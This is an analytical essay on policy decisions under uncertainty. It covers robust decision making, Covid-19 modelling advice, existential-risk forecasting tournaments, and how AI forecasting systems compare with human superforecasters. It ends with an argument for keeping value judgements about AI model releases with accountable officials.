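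Robust decision making starts from a proposed policy. Decision makers set out their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. Analysts then use a computer model to see how the policy performs under many combinations of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. The decision makers revise the policy to deal with those failures, test it again, and weigh the trade-offs of each improvement. The aim is a policy that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

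Suppose officials reviewing a new AI model propose holding it back for 60 days while hospitals repair their software. Analysts could simulate 1,000 futures, varying how fast hospitals work, how much skill an attack requires and how soon a rival releases a similar model. The delay might fail in 300 of them, and in nearly all of those a rival releases its model within the 60 days. The officials could then add a condition that ends the delay early if a rival announces a release, and spend the money saved on helping the slowest hospitals. They would learn where the policy is weak without anyone having to forecast what the rival will do.

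### A water plan in California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplied water to about 800,000 people in a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures, varying six factors such as rainfall and the agency's success in meeting its recycling target. The agency counted the plan as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate, and the plan failed in 120 of the 200 futures.

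Most of the failures shared three conditions: rainfall fell by at least a tenth, less of the rain soaked into underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Lempert and colleagues write that the plan should do reasonably well unless all three happen together. That is too reassuring, because about 36 of the 120 failures fell outside this combination. *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*, a set of workshop slides by Lempert (2008), reports that the three conditions explain 70% of the high-cost futures.

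The biggest improvement came from a simple rule. The agency would check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand and act when the gap grew too large, which would cut the number of failures from 120 to about 30. The agency adopted this rule and added more recycling and more storage of surplus water from wet years, which reduced failures to 25. A more ambitious plan would have removed almost every failure but would have been harder to carry out. The analysts could show this trade-off, but the agency's managers had to decide how much effort the extra safety was worth.

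RAND also surveyed agency staff, local politicians, residents and others at four workshops about the analysis. After the last workshop, 35% said the consequences of bad climate change now seemed more serious, 40% thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely than they had believed, and 75% had more confidence in the planners' ability to cope. Participants rated the method above traditional scenarios for producing results they could use in planning, but strongly disagreed that it was easy to explain to decision makers.

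The analysis therefore changed what people believed, but this does not show that they understood the problem better. The team that had done the analysis also asked the questions, and participants answered straight after the workshops. The 40% figure may reflect a misunderstanding. Some participants may have read a count of 120 failures in 200 futures as a 60% chance of failure, when the count depends on the range of futures the analysts chose to test. However, they had also seen climate forecasts that could have given them good reason to worry.

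*Sample records for robust decision support* summarises a study of flood defences at the Port of Los Angeles that compared robust decision making with a full probabilistic analysis. The two methods led to similar recommendations about whether to invest, but gave decision makers different information. Robust decision making may therefore be useful more for showing people what an answer depends on than for reaching a different answer.

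Water planning is also an easier case than a new technology. The future climate is unfamiliar, but engineers know how rain fills a reservoir and have decades of measurements to check their models against. Nobody has a comparable model of how criminals turn a new AI capability into an attack. If the analysts' model leaves out something important, all 1,000 runs will share that error.

### Pandemic models in government

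An epidemic modeller makes assumptions about how often people meet and how easily a virus passes between them, then calculates how many will become infected. The result may be a forecast of what will happen or a scenario of what would happen under a particular policy. Timing matters a great deal, because if infections double every three and a half days, a government that waits a week faces four times as many infections.

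*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), a report from the public inquiry into how the British government handled Covid-19, describes how modellers advised ministers through a subgroup of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. John Edmunds, a modeller, told the inquiry that the subgroup had been "slow to model the implication of lockdown policies in detail". In early March 2020 it was not clear to him that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers had not stated their aims or said what they would rule out, so scientists had to guess. Choosing what to model was partly a political judgement, and the people making it had neither the authority to do so nor good information about what ministers would accept.

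The subgroup also received more requests than it could handle, many for very specific scenarios. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said officials often asked for more detail than the evidence could support. A model will estimate the effect of closing one kind of shop an hour earlier, but the estimate may be meaningless.

SAGE summarised its discussions as a consensus and only occasionally rated its confidence in a conclusion. Dissenting views did not appear in the minutes, though SAGE's chairs tried to describe the range of opinion when they briefed the prime minister. Hallett concludes that the consensus approach worked on balance, because ministers faced with competing experts would probably have asked which one to believe. But she recommends that future minutes state how confident the group is and explain what is uncertain and why.

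Even clear minutes would not have been enough for some readers. A former deputy cabinet secretary said many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, thought his advisers had presented the science very well, but Vallance wrote in his diary in May 2020, after a meeting about schools, that the "PM is clearly bamboozled". People may say an explanation was helpful without having understood it, which is another reason to be cautious about the surveys of water planners.

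The modellers had little chance to improve their advice, because they rarely heard what ministers had done with it. One adviser said that advice often seemed to vanish into a black hole. In its March 2026 response, the UK government referred to a failure to turn scientific advice into coherent policy transparently and methodically.

Hallett's own report then overstated what a model could show. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The report's summary said that "modelling has established" that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Humpherson (2026) raised this wording for the statistics regulator in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. Connah (2026), replying for the inquiry under the same title,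 said he understood the concern to be about too much certainty and noted that the regulator was not questioning the inquiry's conclusions.

The regulator was right to object to the wording. England did not lock down on 16 March, so nobody can observe how many people would have died if it had, and the estimate depends on how far people would have cut their contacts without being ordered to. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports a stronger criticism from two professors, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who say the inquiry presented speculation as settled fact. But a model can be good evidence that acting earlier would have saved many lives, even if it doesn't establish how many.

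### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

When analysts have no model they trust, they can ask people for probabilities directly. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people estimated long-term risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, who had outstanding records of predicting events. The organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

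The two groups disagreed sharply about AI. The tournament's original report, published in 2023, put the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Participants spent months exchanging arguments and had a financial incentive to persuade one another, but the gap hardly narrowed.

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

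Neither group won, so the results give no reason to favour either group's long-term estimates. Even a clear win would have been only a weak reason to give the winner's estimates more weight, because forecasting how well an AI system will do on a test in two years takes different knowledge from forecasting whether AI will kill everyone by 2100.

Humanity's survival since 2022 also does little to show which group's forecasts were better. If each group's risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts would have expected about a 0.12% chance of extinction in the first three years, and the superforecasters about 0.015%, so both would have been nearly certain that humanity would survive to 2025. Scoring the forecasts in 2100 would not resolve the question, because Brier scores barely distinguish such small probabilities.

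The mistake about AI progress is more informative, since faster progress leaves less time to make powerful systems safe. Both groups may therefore have underestimated the risk. But a superforecaster could accept that AI is advancing faster than she expected and still doubt that a very capable system would want to kill people or be able to. To narrow the long-term dispute, the two groups would need to find possible events in the next few years that they assign different probabilities and that bear on whether a system would have that motive or ability.

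Officials do not always have to wait for that. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. On the experts' estimate of 3%, the rule is worth having if extinction would be at least 333 times as bad as the cost of the rule, since 1 / (0.1 × 0.03) = 333. On the superforecasters' estimate, the figure is about 2,600. Almost anyone would say that extinction is far more than 2,600 times as bad as the cost of a cheap rule, so the two groups could support such a rule without agreeing on the risk. They would have more trouble agreeing on a rule that cost a large share of the economy, or on whether a given rule would remove a tenth of the risk.

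### Stirling's criticism and the analysts' reply

Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, has long argued that calculations like these can hide uncertainty and close down debate. In *The Politics of Uncertainty*, a collection they edited, Scoones and Stirling (2020) argue that people should respond to uncertainty with more democratic debate and shared responsibility rather than ever greater efforts at control. Van Zwanenberg's chapter in the same book, *The unravelling of technocratic orthodoxy*, explains how Stirling adds ambiguity and ignorance to Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. The last column of the table applies these four conditions to the review of a new AI model.

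| Condition | What people know | In a model review |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The possible outcomes and how likely they are | How often a safeguard fails in a standard test |
| Uncertainty | The outcomes, but not how likely they are | Whether criminals will attack hospitals with the model |
| Ambiguity | They disagree about which outcomes count | Whether dependence on a few big developers is a harm |
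| Ignorance | Neither the outcomes nor the likelihoods in full | Uses that nobody has thought of |

Cost-benefit analysis suits risk, while regret tables and robust decision making can cope with uncertainty. Stirling objects that officials often treat uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance as if they were risk. They then present a precise figure as a scientific finding, though it depends on choices about what to count.

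Van Zwanenberg illustrates this with the European dispute over genetically modified crops. In the 1990s British regulators approved an oilseed rape that could survive weedkiller. Denmark and Austria objected that farmers might use more weedkiller, and that the crop might breed with wild plants to produce resistant weeds. The British had accepted that both might happen, but classed them as effects of farming practice rather than of the crop. The disagreement was about what counted as harm, so better data would not have settled it. Denmark was trying to keep chemicals out of the groundwater it relied on for drinking, so it had good reason to count heavier weedkiller use as an effect of the crop.

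The facts were uncertain too. Measurements of how much pollen travelled 100 metres from modified oilseed rape differed by a factor of a billion. Regulators had to decide how much evidence was enough, and critics accused them of deciding inconsistently. When a laboratory study found that modified maize harmed useful insects, British advisers objected that insects in a real field would eat a more varied diet. The objection was reasonable, but the critics said regulators seldom raised such objections when a laboratory study found no harm.

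Analysts can reply that people who decide without calculating also make assumptions, and that unstated assumptions are worse because nobody can challenge them. Lempert and colleagues give an example from 2007, when the US Congress was considering whether to renew a law that had the government cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the law would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack, and almost any other assumption about compensation would have reversed their conclusion. RAND varied the compensation assumption and 16 others, and found that the law would save taxpayers money in a wide range of cases.

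Stirling could cite this example to support his own view, since a precise official estimate had hidden a guess about politics. He and the analysts agree that this was a problem but disagree about how to fix it. RAND's solution was a better calculation, which put the guess on the axis of a graph where members of Congress could see it. Congress renewed the law, though it might have done so without RAND's analysis.

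Deciding without a formal model can make a decision harder to scrutinise. During the pandemic, the British Treasury chose not to use models that combined the epidemic with the economy. Economics Observatory's *How did Treasury policy-makers approach the economic response to Covid-19* describes the Treasury's analysis as considerably more opaque than SAGE's. Ministers still had to trade health against jobs, but outsiders could not tell what they had assumed about either. A combined model might have been badly wrong, but critics could have challenged its specific assumptions.

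Stirling's criticism therefore applies more strongly to single figures than to analysis in general. Robust decision making addresses part of it by testing many assumptions at once. But somebody still chooses the options and the range of futures, and only people with the model and the skill to run it can check how different choices would change the results. The method also doesn't help people who think the whole question is wrong, as the Danes did, even if it produces 1,000 answers.

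But opening up the question takes time. Europe's dispute over modified crops has lasted for decades and stalled regulation for much of that time, and holding a product back meanwhile is a decision with drawbacks. An office with 30 days to review an AI model could compromise by letting the developer and its critics each add one option and one future to the table before anyone fills in the figures. The minister would then receive the recommendation together with the assumptions that would reverse it. In the regret table, for example, delay stops being the best choice once its result in the severe future falls below −30.

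## What human judgement adds when machines forecast well

AI systems now forecast many political and economic events about as well as the best people do, and cheaply. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, describes asking one of these systems how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The answer, 7%, took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%. An official reviewing a new AI model could get estimates this way for every question on her list. How much work she would have left depends on which forecasts she can trust and how much of her job is forecasting.

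### How ForecastBench works

The best-known evidence that AI has caught up is the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, also from July. ForecastBench is a test the institute runs continuously. Each round has 500 questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so no system can have seen them. A program generates half of the questions from data such as share prices and Wikipedia statistics. The other half, called "market" questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether Ukraine would hold a presidential election before a ceasefire.

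The institute adjusts Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions, then converts them to an index:

100 × (1 − √Brier score).

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives forecasting scores on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. The scores reported in October were 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning. Harford describes the superforecasters' score as "a lot better than guesswork and a lot worse than omniscience".

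In July the institute found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no system had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel events.

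"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The results are therefore consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a small lead for either side.

### An old baseline and a visible price

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, on different questions from the ones AI systems answer now. The institute adjusts for the difference in questions but admits that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project had shown that teams do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasting, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round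 with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

Another objection is that forecasters can see the crowd's answer. Each market question comes with the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due, and that price can be read as a probability. Good Judgment points out that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026, a pseudonym) compared 527 entries with the market price. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were less accurate than the price, and none, including the superforecasters' median, was reliably more accurate. The price also explains most of simple systems' performance on these questions. The institute's own basic models scored about 51.5 without seeing the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 when they saw it. They would have scored about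 70.9 by repeating the price they saw.

Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were shown, but the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which reflected ten more days of news. A system could therefore have improved on the price it saw and still counted as losing. Dominus estimates that 69 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored above the earlier price, with Cassi's system and the superforecasters well above it. The analysis does show that much of the apparent skill belongs to the traders who set the price, though not that nobody else added anything. An office reviewing an unreleased model will rarely have a market to consult. This doesn't favour human forecasters in particular, since the superforecasters saw the prices too.

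### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a comparison that avoids both problems. Ten professionals with excellent records answer the same new questions as AI systems, or "bots". The professionals get three days for each question and can discuss it, while the bots cannot see what they decide. Metaculus then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that did best on other questions. On a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

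100 × ln(*b* / *p*),

where *b* is the probability the bots gave and *p* the probability the professionals gave. A negative average means that the professionals did better. The latest result comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
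| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Bots would score −20 if they gave the right answer a 41% probability when the professionals gave it 50%, and −0.26 if they gave it 49.9%. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. When Good Judgment defended human forecasters in July, it cited the large lead that Metaculus's professionals had held in every contest, but that lead has since almost vanished.

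In 2025, Robert de Neufville argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, as he writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), though he also works with a company that makes such systems. It is disputed whether the models will surpass the best humans. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of what happens is unpredictable for anyone. The results so far are compatible with that prediction, but they would look the same if the models were on their way to surpassing people.

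### The forecasts that policy needs

Most of these questions are about what will happen. But an official deciding whether to delay a model needs to know what will happen if she does and if she doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts Alexander consulted in November thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters at conditional forecasting.

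Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose officials delay only the models that look most dangerous. Attacks might then be more common after delays than after prompt releases, even if every delay prevented some. A system could correctly forecast "more attacks if you delay", but an official would be wrong to treat this as a reason not to delay, because she needs to know what the delay causes. Institute researchers are testing whether AI can forecast causes in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Nobody can reload a model release, so it will be hard to check whether skill in the game carries over to real releases.

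Both humans and AI systems have made poor forecasts about AI itself. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, within the year. He cites this as an example of forecasters underestimating AI progress, which he says they have done every year.

People also find it easy to dismiss forecasts they dislike. The writer of Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a verified treaty to slow down AI, a cause his movement supports. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He decided that such systems were probably not good at this kind of question, and admitted that this was "a bad look". He may have been right, since nobody has tested the systems on many questions like it. But people could use the same excuse for almost any unwelcome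 policy forecast. An office would do better to decide, before anyone sees the answers, which kinds of question it will trust a system on.

### People forecasting with AI

In an experiment published in 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people six forecasting questions. Some people had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long out of date, that gave advice in the style of a superforecaster. Others had a version that was deliberately overconfident and neglected base rates. People with either assistant were 24 to 28% more accurate than people with a weaker chatbot that offered no forecasts. Even the flawed assistant helped, which shows that these people had a lot of room to improve. The experiment does not show that people would improve on a system that already forecasts as well as a superforecaster.

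*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a small pilot study in Berkeley on who gains from working with AI. Ming had 78 people in teams of three forecast events from a prediction market, some with a language model and some without. Each person entered a separate forecast. Ming then grouped those with AI by how they had used it. The table shows Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always saying 50% would score 25.

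| Forecaster | People | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| Four AI models alone, on average | | 5.5 |
| Market price | | 3.5 |

Overall, the people with AI averaged about 13.6, little better than people without it and far worse than the models alone. The nine who reasoned back and forth did better than every model. They came close to the market but did not beat it, although Ming writes that they "matched or exceeded" it. Among people with AI, those who were better at seeing another person's point of view made more accurate forecasts. Intelligence test scores predicted accuracy only among people without AI.

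These findings justify a larger study, which Ming is preparing, but they are not yet a guide to hiring. Ming measured many traits, and chance alone would produce a link as strong as the one with perspective-taking in about one test in 25. Teammates answered the same questions, so nine people may amount to only a few independent cases. Some figures are also odd. People who adopted the AI's answers should have scored about as well as the AI, yet their error was nearly twice as large as the AI's. People who checked their guesses with it did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

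Harford gives a different reason for people to keep forecasting, which is that decision makers learn from the process. An official who works out how a rival might respond to a delay may notice an option she would have missed if she had only read a forecast of "35%". Harford also cites work by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. But these are benefits to the forecaster, who can do the exercise and still use the AI's number if it is better than hers.

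### One mistake in many offices

Averaging a person's forecast with a machine's can improve on the machine's alone, even if the person is less accurate, provided the two make different mistakes. In Tetlock's study, averaging cancelled out much of the error of the "hedgehogs", experts who relied on one big idea, because their mistakes differed. Averaging helps less if everyone consults similar models, since their mistakes are then more alike.

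Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for forecasts on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. If *k* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *r*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

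independent ones. With three models and a correlation of 0.77, that is about 1.2. Five agencies that each asked a different model and got similar answers might think they had five opinions in agreement, when they had little more than one.

However, the figure of 0.77 overstates how much the models share a bias. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two people who know nothing and always say 50% would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because each outcome would make both of them wrong by the same amount. All three models did overestimate the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Spiro suggests that overlapping training data and similar training methods may be responsible. The models were old and could not search for news, so current systems may share fewer or more mistakes.

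Spiro also checked 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch for signs that the models' biases had spread to people, and found none. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus's users are also unusually skilled, and an overworked official may be more inclined than they are to defer to a model.

Suppose an AI system has a mean squared error of 0.100. Averaging its forecasts with those of an equally accurate model lowers the error to about 0.089 if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.77. Averaging them with the forecasts of a person whose error is 0.120 lowers it to about 0.082 if her errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the system's. The person helps more, despite being less accurate, because her errors are less correlated with the system's. She would lose this advantage if she read the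 system's forecast before making her own.

### Cheap prediction and the value of weighing

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued in *Prediction Machines* (2018) that AI makes judgement more valuable by making prediction cheaper, much as cheaper coffee would raise the demand for sugar. By judgement they mean working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be. This is close to what Vickers called value judgement, and much narrower than judgement in the ordinary sense, which includes deciding what is true.

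An office reviewing ten AI models illustrates the argument. At first its officials know only that about one model in five is dangerous. One official thinks releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as delaying a harmless one, so she would delay any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. A colleague thinks it is 19 times as bad and would delay any model with more than a 5% chance. As far as they know, each model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, so both would delay all ten, and their disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

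Then an AI system gives them separate estimates of 2, 4, 7, 9, 13, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50%. The first official now wants to release four models and her colleague only two. They have to settle how bad a dangerous release would be, because that determines whether the other two models are released.

In cases like this one, though, better prediction raises the value of weighing outcomes only up to a point. Perfect forecasts would identify the two dangerous models, so both officials would delay those and release the other eight, and their disagreement would stop mattering again. But few real models are simply dangerous or harmless. If a model helps both hospitals and the people attacking them, officials have to weigh the benefit against the harm even if they know exactly how much it will help each.

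Good forecasts do not guarantee good decisions, even when everyone agrees on the aim. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) mentions M6, a financial forecasting competition that highlighted the difference between predicting well and making profitable decisions.

### Whether machines can learn the weighing

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb accept that a machine may learn to predict people's judgement from enough examples of their choices. If a minister delayed every model with a forecast risk above 12% and released every model below it, a simple program could infer that she considers a dangerous release about seven times as bad as a needless delay (0.88 / 0.12), and apply that ratio to the next case. But few ministers make hundreds of comparable choices, and the harms differ each time.

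In *TASTE*, a test with more cases, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI, then tested whether models could tell which of two proposals a researcher had preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, narrowly better than guessing, and no other model did clearly better than chance. The estimate for experienced researchers was 77%.

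That 77% applies only to clear cases. When the researchers first scored proposals for the same question, they agreed on which was better just 53% of the time, barely above chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68% where the researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals where the researcher was confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. For the excluded pairs, there may be no common standard for a machine to learn. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and nobody carried out the proposed research to check which judgements were right.

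Even so, the models made some crude mistakes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues supplied examples of researchers' preferences, models often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model taught from a minister's past decisions might likewise pick up shortcuts instead of her values.

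People also did better than AI in another test of open-ended work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents read a field's papers up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared these with what the field published in 2026. This comparison could reward following fashion, but experts who did not know which ideas came from AI gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals unlike any human paper, so these were probably not neglected opportunities. The models were better at finding promising directions than at turning them into concrete plans.

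None of this proves that machines cannot learn to weigh outcomes. Choosing a research proposal partly means forecasting whether it will work, and experts' preferences are only a rough standard of quality. The gap could also close quickly, as the forecasting gap did between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

### Answering for a choice of values

Even if a later system could predict a minister's decisions correctly 95% of the time, there would still be a reason to let the minister decide. Pollsters can often predict an election, but a government that cancelled the vote and installed the predicted winner would take something from the voters even if the prediction was right. People vote partly to settle who has the authority to choose, and a forecast of their vote doesn't give anyone that authority.

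The same holds for deciding how much risk the public should bear for faster innovation. A minister can explain her choice to the people it harms, change her mind after hearing them, and lose her job, whereas a system that predicts her choice holds no office from which it could be removed. This argument would apply even to a machine that cared about the outcome, so it does not depend on Smith's claim that machines only reckon.

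Machines can still do a great deal. Ministers already let officials apply weights that parliament or the cabinet has set, and a machine could apply them too, as long as someone with authority reviews the weights and can change them. Learning the weights from past decisions is riskier. A system trained on the Dutch tax authority's decisions before October 2019 would have learned to reclaim a family's whole childcare benefit over a small missing payment, and predicting officials' decisions accurately would not have justified reclaiming the money.

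Leaving a decision to a person may lead to a worse outcome. If a machine's weighing of the options would have led to fewer deaths, and that outcome is better by the public's own standards, a minister who insists on deciding for herself owes the public an explanation of why human choice is worth the additional deaths. Saying that the machine can't weigh the options will be a bad explanation if tests later show that it can.

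Someone deciding whether to release an AI model can publish her judgement of how bad each possible mistake would be separately from the forecast. If an AI system forecasts a 12% chance of serious misuse, and she delays the model because she considers a dangerous release ten times as bad as a needless delay, critics can accept the 12% and still argue that ten is too high. If a dangerous release were only five times as bad, the same forecast would favour releasing the model.
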